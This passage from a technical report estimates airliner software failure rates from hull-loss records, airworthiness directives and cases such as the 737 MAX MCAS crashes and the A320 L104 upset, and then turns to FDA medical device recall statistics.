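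The low estimate of flight hours counts only the types that entered service after the standard. Boeing does not give departures by type, but dividing a type's hull losses by its hull-loss rate gives the number. The 737-600 to -900 series has had 23 hull losses at 0.16 per million departures, which makes about 144 million departures. The same calculation gives 35 million for Embraer's E-Jets, 25 million for the A320neo family, 22 million for the larger Bombardier regional jets and 7 million for the 737 MAX. At the fleet's lifetime average of two hours per flight, these add up to about 460 million hours. The calculation does not work for the 787, which has no hull losses in Boeing's count, but including it and other long-haul types brings the total to at least half a billion hours.

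One billion hours is a reasonable working figure, since older airplanes have also received newer equipment. With no hull losses, the 95% upper bounds are:

- 3.0 ÷ 10⁹ hours = 3 × 10⁻⁹ hull losses per flight hour from implementation faults in all the software on an airplane.
- 3 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 100 = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour for the average catastrophic failure condition.

For comparison, there were six hull losses from all causes in 78.3 million hours in 2025, a rate of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Implementation faults could therefore account for at most about 4% of hull losses at that rate.

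The second step takes its figure of 100 catastrophic conditions from aviation's certification arithmetic, and Bishop likewise assumes 100 critical systems per aircraft. If the true number were 20, the average would be five times higher. The average is also a poor guide to any particular function, because one bad function could account for the entire 3 × 10⁻⁹ while the other 99 contributed nothing. For a new aircraft type with ten million hours and no hull losses, its own record supports an upper bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

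Even so, the record is far better than pre-service testing could have demonstrated. The lowest failure rate that tests can establish is about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Bishop calculates that if each of the 100 systems failed catastrophically at that rate, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. At the time, airliners had about 40 accidents a year from all causes, fatal or not.

### Adding the requirements faults

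Daniels and Tudor name four accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe in the circumstances: two A320 runway overruns, at Warsaw in 1993 and São Paulo in 2007, and the two 737 MAX crashes. With four accidents in a billion hours, the calculation becomes:

- Measured rate: 4 ÷ 10⁹ = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.
- Upper bound at 95%: 18.3 ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.
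- Upper bound for the average catastrophic condition: 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 100, or about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

The A320 entered service in 1988, so its original software predates DO-178B. Counting only the newer types leaves a record of two accidents, both involving the 737 MAX, in half a billion flight hours.

| Exposure | Upper bound, implementation faults only | Upper bound, requirements faults included |
|---|---|---|
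| Types introduced after DO-178B, 0.5 billion hours | 6 × 10⁻⁹ (no accidents) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ (2 accidents) |
| Working figure, 1 billion hours | 3 × 10⁻⁹ (no accidents) | 9 × 10⁻⁹ (4 accidents) |
| All large jets since 1993, 1.5 billion hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ (no accidents) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ (4 accidents) |

Including requirements faults raises the bound by a factor of two or three, which is about as large as the uncertainty from the hours. The true effect may be larger, because Daniels and Tudor give the four accidents only as examples. However, the software was only one of several causes of each accident.

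The difference is much greater when measured in deaths. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, equal to 31% of the 1,115 deaths on board that Boeing counts for 2016 to 2025. The difference is also much greater for the 737 MAX alone, which has made about 7.4 million departures, or some 18 million flight hours at the 2025 average of 2.4 hours per flight. Two accidents in that time, both from one function, give a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is over a thousand times the upper bound for the average condition. Most of those hours came after Boeing had corrected the software, so the rate for the original version was far higher.

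### Failures that did not become accidents

A hull loss requires the software to fail and everything else to fail to save the airplane. Bishop expresses this as

accident rate = P(accident, if the software fails dangerously) × dangerous failure rate

He estimates that backup systems of a different design prevent at most 99 accidents in 100, and that a crew under stress may save nine in ten of the airplanes that the backups do not. On these estimates, about one dangerous failure in 1,000 would still cause an accident.

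The formula can also be used to estimate the dangerous failure rate from the accident rate. If the accident rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and one dangerous failure in 1,000 causes an accident, the dangerous failure rate could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Over a billion hours, that would mean 3,000 dangerous failures but only three expected hull losses, so the hull-loss record cannot rule out a rate that high.

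Daniels similarly worries that the industry has relied less on automation than it thinks. In his example, a Boeing 777 went out of control after a unit supplying air and motion data failed, and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels also sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. If they are, the same software would cause more accidents.

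Repairs help too, because engineers can remove a software fault from every airplane once they have found it. Bishop models this for a program with N dangerous faults:

expected accidents over the fleet's life ≤ N × P(accident per failure) ÷ P(successful fix per failure)

In his example, the software has one fault, and engineers have a 10% chance of diagnosing and fixing it after each failure. The fault therefore causes ten failures on average before they fix it. If one in 1,000 failures causes an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.01, however large the fleet becomes, provided that the fleet is grounded during each attempted repair. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected numbers roughly double, to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years of sales, the accident rate averages 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ without repairs.

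Bishop chose these inputs as realistic estimates, and the model assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. The 737 MAX shows that the estimates can be badly wrong. Its second crash came 19 weeks after the first, while the fleet was still flying, and the function that caused both crashes led to far more than one accident per 1,000 failures. But the model offers a plausible reason why airliners do so much better than testing alone would predict, which is that their safety depends partly on the people who investigate incidents and order repairs.

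### What airworthiness directives count

When regulators find an unsafe condition in an aircraft type, they issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to correct it. Directives therefore record some software faults that never caused an accident. One published by the US Department of Transportation required new flight control software on certain airplanes because deficiencies in the old version "could prevent continued safe flight and landing". Regulators have long used this phrase to describe catastrophic conditions.

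In *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (1996), the reliability engineer Martin Shooman used directives to estimate how often such problems occur. Bishop cites the paper as evidence that avionics perform far better than testing alone would give reason to expect, and suggests analysing directives to estimate how many dangerous faults a similar new system might contain.

That second use suits the data better than calculating a failure rate. A directive records that regulators acted on a fault. The fault may have caused fifty failures in flight before they acted, or none if an engineer found it on the ground. Dividing directives by flight hours gives the rate at which regulators act on known faults, and misses faults that nobody has found or that manufacturers fix voluntarily. Shooman's study also came out less than four years after DO-178B, when most airliners in service still carried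 software written under earlier rules.

A later count covers more recent airplanes but does not separate software from hardware. Ed Hurst, a researcher at a data company, sorted nearly 450 directives on jetliners from April 1998 to June 2000, excluding those on engines. Aviation Today reported that fewer than 5% concerned avionics, or at most 22. If the fleet then flew about 40 million hours a year, somewhat below Bishop's later figure, there were at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ avionics directives per flight hour.

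This figure includes hardware faults in avionics, so the rate for avionics software alone must be lower. However, it leaves out the software that controls engines, and may miss some that Hurst categorized separately under flight control systems. David Evans, who reported the count, was not reassured by it. Pilots often reported screens going blank and having to work around their flight management systems, and he suspected that regulators lacked the expertise to act on such problems. He pointed out that directives tend to follow crashes. Structural and electrical faults dominated Hurst's list after accidents had drawn attention to both.

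### Incident reports and case studies

US airlines also file service difficulty reports, which describe malfunctions and defects found in operation or maintenance. These reports should capture many more minor software failures than directives do, but the reporting gaps that Mutuel and colleagues described make it hard to calculate a failure rate from them. The Flight Safety Foundation published a study of whether combining such sources could reveal hazards before they caused accidents. The obstacles included companies' concerns about proprietary information and competition, and data in formats too varied to combine easily.

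Researchers have instead studied selected events in detail. *Software contributions to aircraft adverse events* (Favarò, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed five accidents and incidents step by step to show how the software interacted with sensors and other systems. Bad sensor data often triggered dormant faults. In some cases, features meant to protect the airplane in normal conditions contributed to the accident in unusual ones. Software could also endanger an airplane while meeting its requirements, which agrees with what Daniels and Tudor say about hull losses. Five selected cases cannot show how common these problems are, because there is no count of similar events or measure of exposure from which to calculate a rate.

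A larger collection, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, has the same limitation. It sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 to see how software is most likely to fail. The list mixes spacecraft with aircraft, and a spacecraft that flies once has little in common with an airliner that flies several times a day. The list can help designers decide which kinds of failure to guard against, but dividing 55 by the airline fleet's flight hours would not give a meaningful failure rate.

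Daniels thought the ideal study would use the service history of software developed to DO-178B, but doubted that industry would release the data or even had it. He proposed an experiment instead. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, while another verified it to Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. Comparing the faults found with the effort spent would show what each level adds, but would not give a failure rate in service.

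### Early measurements

Few published measurements give both errors and hours, and some of those that do are from the 1970s. *Reliability Measurement For Operational Avionics Software* (Thacker and Ovadia, 1979), written for NASA, reports data on the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. One software release entered service in May 1977. Over the next 13 months, the fleet found one error in it and the Naval Weapons Center, which supplied the data, found two. All three were minor annoyances. The monthly figures add up to 158,590 flight hours, which gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, or one in about 53,000 hours. The report gives a mean time between failures of 4,062 hours, which does not follow from its own table.

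A later release, still under test, produced 19 errors in 388 flight hours, or one every 20 hours. One of them made the whole system fail. Given this contrast, it would be misleading to apply a rate from flight testing to software in service. Both figures count each distinct error only once, though a pilot may have met the same one many times.

Three years later, Hogle and Blythe gathered airline and manufacturer data for the FAA in *Digital Systems Technical Analysis* (1982). Digital avionics units could generally run for more than 2,000 hours before a mechanic removed them, and workshops confirmed a failure in about half of the removed units. The data did not separate software failures from hardware failures, and software failures that workshops could not reproduce may have caused some of the unconfirmed removals.

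### Rates by severity

These measurements come from different decades and count different things, so they cannot be combined to calculate the number of minor failures per crash. The largest gap in the data is for failures of intermediate severity, which injure people or frighten a crew without destroying the airplane.

| Event, from least to most severe | Rate | Data or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a digital avionics unit, early 1980s | Up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per unit hour, about half confirmed as failures | Data, with hardware and software combined |
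| Minor software error, A-7 aircraft, 1977–78 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Data, from one military program |
| Avionics fault leading to a directive, 1998–2000 | Up to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Count from data, hours estimated; includes hardware, excludes engines |
| Dangerous software failure, usually contained by the crew or a backup | Up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Inference from the hull-loss bound and Bishop's one in 1,000 |
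| Loss of control with injuries, airplane survives | No rate | Case studies only |
| Hull loss involving a requirements fault | 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour; upper bound 9 × 10⁻⁹ | Accidents from data, hours estimated |
| Hull loss from an implementation fault | None recorded; upper bound 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Accidents from data, hours estimated |
| Hull loss from an implementation fault, average per catastrophic condition | Upper bound 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour | Inference, assuming 100 conditions |
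| Hull loss from any cause, 2025 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour | Data, for comparison |

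## What the notable airliner software failures show

Investigation reports and airworthiness directives explain how software contributed to accidents, which the fleet-wide figures do not. They also cover faults that never destroyed an airplane. Selected cases cannot give an overall failure rate, but a rate for one function can be calculated in the few cases where flight hours are known or can be estimated.

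### Two runway overruns

An airliner's thrust reversers and ground spoilers must not deploy in flight. (Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway.) In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore block these devices until the airplane has landed, and the requirements have to define "landed" using conditions that sensors can measure.

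When a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in September 1993, its spoilers needed either about six tonnes of load on each main landing gear leg or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the load on both legs. The crew expected a crosswind, so they flew faster than usual and touched down on the right leg first, but by then the wind had moved behind them. The left leg came down about nine seconds later, and the wheels meanwhile slid over the wet runway without spinning up. The pilots could not override the logic. The airplane ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. Airbus later reduced the load that the logic required. *Abstracts of References and Incidents* (Ladkin, 1998) lists Warsaw as one of four places where fatal A320 accidents had happened by then.

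The second overrun, at São Paulo in July 2007, killed 199 people. Mechanics had deactivated the right engine's reverser on a TAM Airlines A320, which the rules allowed. On landing, the left thrust lever went to reverse while the right one stayed in the climb position. The spoilers would open only if neither lever was commanding forward thrust, and the automatic brakes depended on the spoilers. As a result, the spoilers and automatic brakes did not work while the right engine kept pushing the airplane forward. Brazilian investigators could not establish whether the pilot had left the lever there or the lever mechanism had failed. Airbus had developed a warning for a lever left forward on landing, but it was optional and this airplane did not have it.

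Both requirements had sensible reasons. A lever set to climb usually means the pilot wants to take off again, and spoilers would then be dangerous. But each requirement left out a situation that eventually occurred, and the software did what the requirement specified.

### How MCAS worked

The engines on the Boeing 737 MAX are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward. At high angles of attack, meaning a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, they generate extra lift that makes the nose rise too easily. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. It worked as follows:

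1. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It could move it by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.
2. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the angle still appeared too high.

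MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the airplane's two sensors. An earlier design had also required a high g-force to activate and could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect, it removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, react within a few seconds, pull back and correct the trim. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and switch off its electric motors. The rule against single points of failure applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. A major condition on its own also requires only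 Level C software, but the MCAS code may have had to meet a higher level because it shared a computer with the autopilot.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested these assumptions too narrowly. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. On a real airplane, a false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening.

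### The two 737 MAX accidents

In October 2018, technicians fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a repaired sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the crew landed safely after switching off the stabilizer motors. On the flight after that, from Jakarta on 29 October, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

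On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after takeoff, and its reading rose to about 75 degrees. The pilots switched off the electric trim motors, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the airplane was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the air loads. They switched the motors back on, and MCAS activated again. The airplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

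Every nose-down command in these flights was the correct output for the inputs the software received. A test that fed in 75 degrees and checked the output against the requirements would have passed.

One fault on the 737 MAX was in the implementation rather than the requirements. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every airplane when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Neither of the airplanes that crashed had one. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have given the crews and mechanics a clue to the cause.

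### The accident rate at the grounding

The 737 MAX had flown roughly a million hours when regulators grounded it in March 2019. Nobody publishes the exact number, but delivery figures give a good estimate. Boeing delivered 74 aircraft in 2017, 256 in 2018 and the rest of the 387 in early 2019, which adds up to about 270 aircraft-years of service at 3,500 to 4,000 flight hours a year.

- Measured rate: 2 ÷ 10⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per flight hour.
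- Upper bound at 95%: 6.3 ÷ 10⁶ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁶.
- Lower bound at 95%: 0.36 ÷ 10⁶ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The measured rate is 2,000 times the 10⁻⁹ that the FAA associates with catastrophic conditions, and even the lower bound is 360 times that figure. Choosing an aircraft type because it crashed biases the estimate upwards, but this bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since investigators traced both accidents to the same function.

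The same record looks acceptable against the target Boeing was working to. MCAS activated on a false reading in three known flights, one of which landed safely. Three in a million hours is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the 10⁻⁵ that the FAA's guidance gives for a major condition. The sensors failed about as rarely as they were supposed to, but Boeing misjudged what would happen when they did.

Soon after the first crash, the FAA made its own estimate, which a US House committee made public in December 2019. FAA staff expected that, without a fix to MCAS, a fleet growing to about 4,800 airplanes would have about 15 fatal accidents over its life. If each airplane flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would log about 430 million hours, which puts the estimate at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour. That is 35 times the usual figure for catastrophic conditions, but the FAA let the fleet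 keep flying and ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on new software.

Even that estimate was far too low. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the failure correctly, but only one of the three crews who faced it landed safely. The fleet flew about 400,000 hours between the two crashes, and at the FAA's estimated rate the chance of a second accident in that time was about 1.4%. The measured rate is nearly 60 times the FAA's, though two accidents are too few to determine the ratio precisely.

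The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Bad sensor data

The Boeing 777 that Daniels cited as an example of overreliance on automation was a Malaysia Airlines flight that left Perth in August 2005. Its air data and inertial reference unit measured the airplane's motion with several accelerometers and could keep working after one failed. The unit had stopped using one that failed in 2001. When a second failed during the flight, a software error made the unit use data from the first again. The autopilot pitched the nose up to 18 degrees, and the airspeed fell from 270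 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth with no injuries. The FAA then ordered airlines to reinstall an earlier version of the software.

Qantas Flight 72 had a similar fault in October 2008, with a worse outcome. One of three data units on an Airbus A330 began sending brief, wildly wrong values, including false angles of attack. When such a spike appeared, the flight control computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike was present when that period ended, they accepted it as real. This happened twice, and both times the airplane pitched down sharply. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Other protections limited how long each nose-down command lasted, and the crew recovered and landed at a nearby airfield.

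The Australian Transport Safety Bureau called this a design limitation in the algorithm. The programmers had implemented the algorithm as specified, but nobody had considered two spikes with that timing. Airbus redesigned the filter. The investigators never found the cause of the spikes. They considered a particle strike on the unit's electronics but lacked the evidence to confirm it.

Unusually, the Australian report gives exposure figures for both parts of the failure:

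| Event | Count and exposure | Measured rate | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data unit starts sending spikes | 3 in 128 million unit hours | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit hour | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Spikes cause a pitch-down on an A330 or A340 | 1 in 28 million flight hours | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

A failure that seriously injures a few people but leaves the airplane flyable fits the hazardous category, for which the FAA's figure is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The measured rate meets that figure, but the upper bound is slightly above it. A function can therefore contain a serious requirements fault and still have a record consistent with its target, because the conditions that trigger the fault are so rare. The same record would be far too poor for a catastrophic condition, since its upper bound is 170 times the 10⁻⁹ per hour figure for that category.

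### Faults that appear after long running

In 2015, the FAA issued a directive on the Boeing 787's generator control units, which manage its electrical power. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter in a unit's software would overflow, and the unit would shut down its generator as a precaution. If an airline had switched on all four main units together, all four generators would shut down together, and the airplane would lose its AC power in any phase of flight. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory test before it had happened in flight. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at least every 120 days until new software was ready.

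The number 248 is strong evidence that the cause was a counter overflow. A signed 32-bit counter that goes up every hundredth of a second reaches its maximum of about 2.1 billion after 248.6 days.

Two years later, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered similar restarts for the Airbus A350. Some of its systems had lost contact with the airplane's data network in service, and Airbus found that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. The effects ranged from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of some functions. Airlines had to restart the airplane before then, and Airbus later provided corrected software. The period again matches a power of two, since 2²⁹ milliseconds is 149.1 hours, though that could be a coincidence.

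Four generators give little protection when their control units all run the same software and were started at the same time. The orders required frequent restarts, which keep such a fault from causing a failure.

### The A320 software withdrawn in 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account as reproduced by the website NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French investigation authority, puts the duration at four to five seconds. The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the movement.

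The command had come from an elevator aileron computer (ELAC). The A320 has two, one of which monitors the other and can take over. The BEA thought the upset probably happened during a switch between them. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) reports that engineers at Thales, which made the computers, examined them and found no defect. The investigators also ruled out turbulence, the pilots and the sensors.

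Airbus engineers concluded by elimination that a high-energy particle had struck the computer and changed a bit in its memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Such a strike would leave no damage to find afterwards. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert sent to airlines, attributed the problem to solar flares and said that it affected one type of ELAC only when running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not vulnerable. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", and by August the NTSB had yet to publish its final report.

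A software update can make an airplane vulnerable to particles because software is part of the protection against them. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners typically use memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and compare the answers. Software can add another layer of protection, as it did on the A380's landing gear system, which Daniels helped to program. That software kept three copies of all critical data so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

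Daniels offers the guess that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check and the software did not protect well enough. Airbus has published nothing that would confirm this. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, was astonished that a company could get such a design right, develop it further and then get it wrong. The same message cites a Reuters report in which Thales said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

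Airbus's list of modifications describes L104 as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", so an update intended to make the airplane safer seems to have introduced a potentially catastrophic fault. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warned that an elevator movement of this kind could exceed the airplane's structural strength, causing "loss of continued safe flight and landing". Software that can cause such an outcome normally has to be Level A, although none of these documents states L104's level.

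The repair was quick once Airbus had identified the version. On 28 November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to return to version L103+ before the next flight with passengers. The order covered 2,007 US-registered airplanes, about 550 of which may have needed the change. The FAA estimated that it would take three hours' work and cost $255 per airplane. Airbus estimated that about 6,000 airplanes were potentially affected worldwide. Fewer than 100 of these still needed the change when Flying published *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

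The order came 29 days after the upset. If 6,000 airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year, they logged about 1.4 million hours in that time with the fault still present. One known upset in more than 1.4 million hours is a measured rate below 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Airbus has not disclosed how long the airplanes had already been flying with L104, so we can't tell how far below. Daniels is surprised that the upset came so soon after the software's release, and infers that particle strikes are fairly common but most avionics handle them well.

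The A320 family's flight controls had been in service for decades, but only the hours flown with L104 could provide evidence about a fault that L104 introduced.

### The 737 flight guidance flaw of 2026

In August 2026, Boeing told airlines about a flaw in the 737's flight management computer, which guides the airplane along its programmed route. The flaw can appear when pilots abandon a landing and then change the route. According to Boeing, the system may wrongly switch from vertical navigation, which follows the programmed heights, to a simpler mode that only holds a speed or a rate of climb (Corry, 2026, *Boeing works to correct 737 flight guidance software flaw*). The pilots then have to manage the height themselves at a busy moment. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* described the circumstances as rare, but nobody has published the count of events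 needed to calculate a rate.

An FAA review board decided on 2 October that the flaw was not a safety concern, because the pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous" (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). Boeing is writing a correction, and the FAA chose to issue an advisory bulletin instead of a mandatory directive.

This decision relies on pilots to deal with the failure, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS did, but it is much easier to defend. The software stops providing help that pilots train to do without, whereas MCAS pushed the nose down against them. The board also had reports from actual use, while Boeing had to predict how crews would react.

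WestJet, a Canadian airline, encountered the flaw in November 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, which relied on reports in the aviation press, Boeing did not tell its other customers for nearly two years. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, found that many US airlines had avoided the software anyway. They kept using a version nearly a decade old because the newer one, U14, had numerous other glitches. Some called the old version the lesser of two evils. The 737-7 and 737-10 run only on U14, so airlines cannot use the old version on them. United was refusing to accept new airplanes with U14.

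A count of accidents would include none of these glitches, and a count of airworthiness directives leaves out any flaw that leads only to an advisory bulletin. A faulty version also has fewer reported failures when airlines avoid it, so an analyst has to divide the number of failures by the hours flown with U14, not the hours flown by the whole 737 fleet.

### Which faults more checking of the code would have caught

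| Case | What was wrong | Deaths | Would more verification against the requirements have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320, Warsaw | Definition of having landed | 2 | No |
| A320, São Paulo | Spoiler logic with one lever forward | 199 | No |
| 737 MAX, MCAS | One sensor; repeated, large nose-down movements | 346 | No |
| 737 MAX, sensor alert | Alert missing without an optional gauge | None attributed | Yes |
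| 777, Perth | Data accepted from a failed accelerometer | 0 | Probably |
| A330, Qantas 72 | Filter let through a second spike | 0 | No |
| 787, generator control | Counter overflow | 0 | Yes |
| A350, data network | Lost connections after 149 hours | 0 | Probably |
| A320, version L104 | Weak protection against a flipped bit | 0 | Unknown |
| 737, version U14 | Wrong change of guidance mode | 0 | Probably |

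A tester can find the 787's fault without running a computer for 248 days, either by setting the counter just below its maximum and waiting a second or by using a tool that searches the code for possible overflows. DO-178B already called for overflow tests of functions that depend on time, so doing those tests more thoroughly should have been enough to find the fault.

The 777 and U14 faults are harder to find because only a particular sequence of events triggers them. To find the 777 fault, a tester would have had to fail one accelerometer and then fail another while the first failure was still on record. But the unit was meant to keep working with failed parts, so a thorough test plan should include that sequence. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly, and no amount of testing can cover them all.

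L104 could belong in either group. If its requirements called for protected copies of critical data and the programmers left them out, a code review could have found the omission. If nobody wrote such a requirement, the code could have passed every test and still been vulnerable.

All 547 deaths in these cases occurred in accidents involving requirements faults. This partly reflects which cases became notable, and the software was never the only cause. But it is consistent with Rushby's report that most errors in aircraft software come from incorrect requirements. He points out that the demanding test coverage at Level A, besides finding coding mistakes, forces engineers to write requirements almost as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement calls for. An engineer working at that level of detail might question a strange requirement. But the tests would still have confirmed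 that MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, as specified, without showing that this was too much.

Finding that kind of fault requires checking the assumptions behind the requirements, which the engineers who assess the airplane's hazards do before programming starts. For MCAS, a simulator session with an unprepared crew, a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms would have tested the most important assumption. Feeding pairs of spikes with varied timing into a model of the A330's filter could have exposed the filter's weakness before anyone wrote the code.

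## Measuring the record of medical device software

Airlines log every flight hour, but few hospitals record how long each infusion pump has run. The United States has large public databases of device recalls and injuries, but almost no data on how much the devices are used, which is needed to calculate failure rates. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how large a part software plays in recalls. They can estimate a failure rate for only a few devices.

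### What the US databases count

A recall is a company's removal or correction of a device that does not comply with the laws the FDA enforces, usually because it is defective or could harm someone. The device often stays where it is. Many software recalls are software updates, and some only change the instructions. In September 2026, for example, the FDA listed a correction in which GE HealthCare updated the instructions for its Portrait monitoring software.

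The FDA sorts recalls by risk. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means that harm is unlikely. These classes are unrelated to the safety classes in IEC 62304. The US Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) reports that companies began 3,934 recalls in the five fiscal years to September 2024, of which 350 were Class I, 3,468 Class II and 116 Class III. The companies found the problem in 96% of cases, and the FDA ordered none of the recalls.

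Reports of individual injuries and malfunctions go into a separate database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving a device, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. FDA officials told GAO that they receive two to four million reports a year. More than 90% come from manufacturers, according to *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012). One of these researchers tested the system by reporting a software vulnerability in a defibrillator, and the report took nine months to appear. Some required reports are never filed; FDA inspectors found, for example, that one maker of warming blankets had not reported burns to patients.

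Neither database gives a failure rate. A recall, like an airworthiness directive, records a decision about a fault, not how many times the fault caused a failure. Recalls also vary widely in size. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) describes a software recall that covered 11 surgical instruments. In early 2026, a single recall covered 86 million medical kits because of doubts about their sterility. The recall database gives the quantity sold, but not how many devices are still in use or how many hours they have been used.

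Even counting recalls takes some care, because the database has a separate entry for each affected product. Alemzadeh's team downloaded 13,413 entries, which described only 5,294 recalls.

### How many recalls involve software

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7%, to software failures.

Alemzadeh and colleagues did the most detailed later study, covering 2006 to 2011. They searched the stated recall reasons for 461 words such as "software", "battery" and "sensor", then read the 4,200 recalls that matched. Including some that the search had missed, they found 1,210 recalls caused by failures of a device's computer, a category that includes its circuits, battery, sensors and displays. Software accounted for 778 of these, or 64%, and for 14.7% of all recalls.

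Of the 1,210 computer-related recalls, 42 (3.5%) were Class I. Alemzadeh's team also looked for Class II recalls in which the company had mentioned injury, death or an immediate physical danger such as an overdose. With these included, 197 recalls (16%) were safety-critical. Later writers have sometimes misreported how serious the recalls were. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* (Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza, 2023) states that 94% carried a risk of death or serious injury, but that figure combines Class I and Class II, and Class II includes faults that could cause only temporary harm.

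Software recalls were less likely to be Class I than the other computer-related recalls. Of the 778 software recalls, 14 (1.8%) were Class I, compared with 28 of the other 432 (6.5%). *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports a similar difference in a sample of 193 recalls. The FDA had attributed 21 of them to software design, and two of those were Class I, compared with 41 of the other 172.

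| Period | Software recalls | All recalls | Software share | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 242 | 3,140 | 7.7% | FDA |
| 2006–2011 | 778 | 5,294 | 14.7% | Alemzadeh and colleagues |
| January 2009–May 2011 | 279 | 1,845 | 15.1% | Kramer and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2025 | 31 | 236 | 13.1% | Sedgwick |
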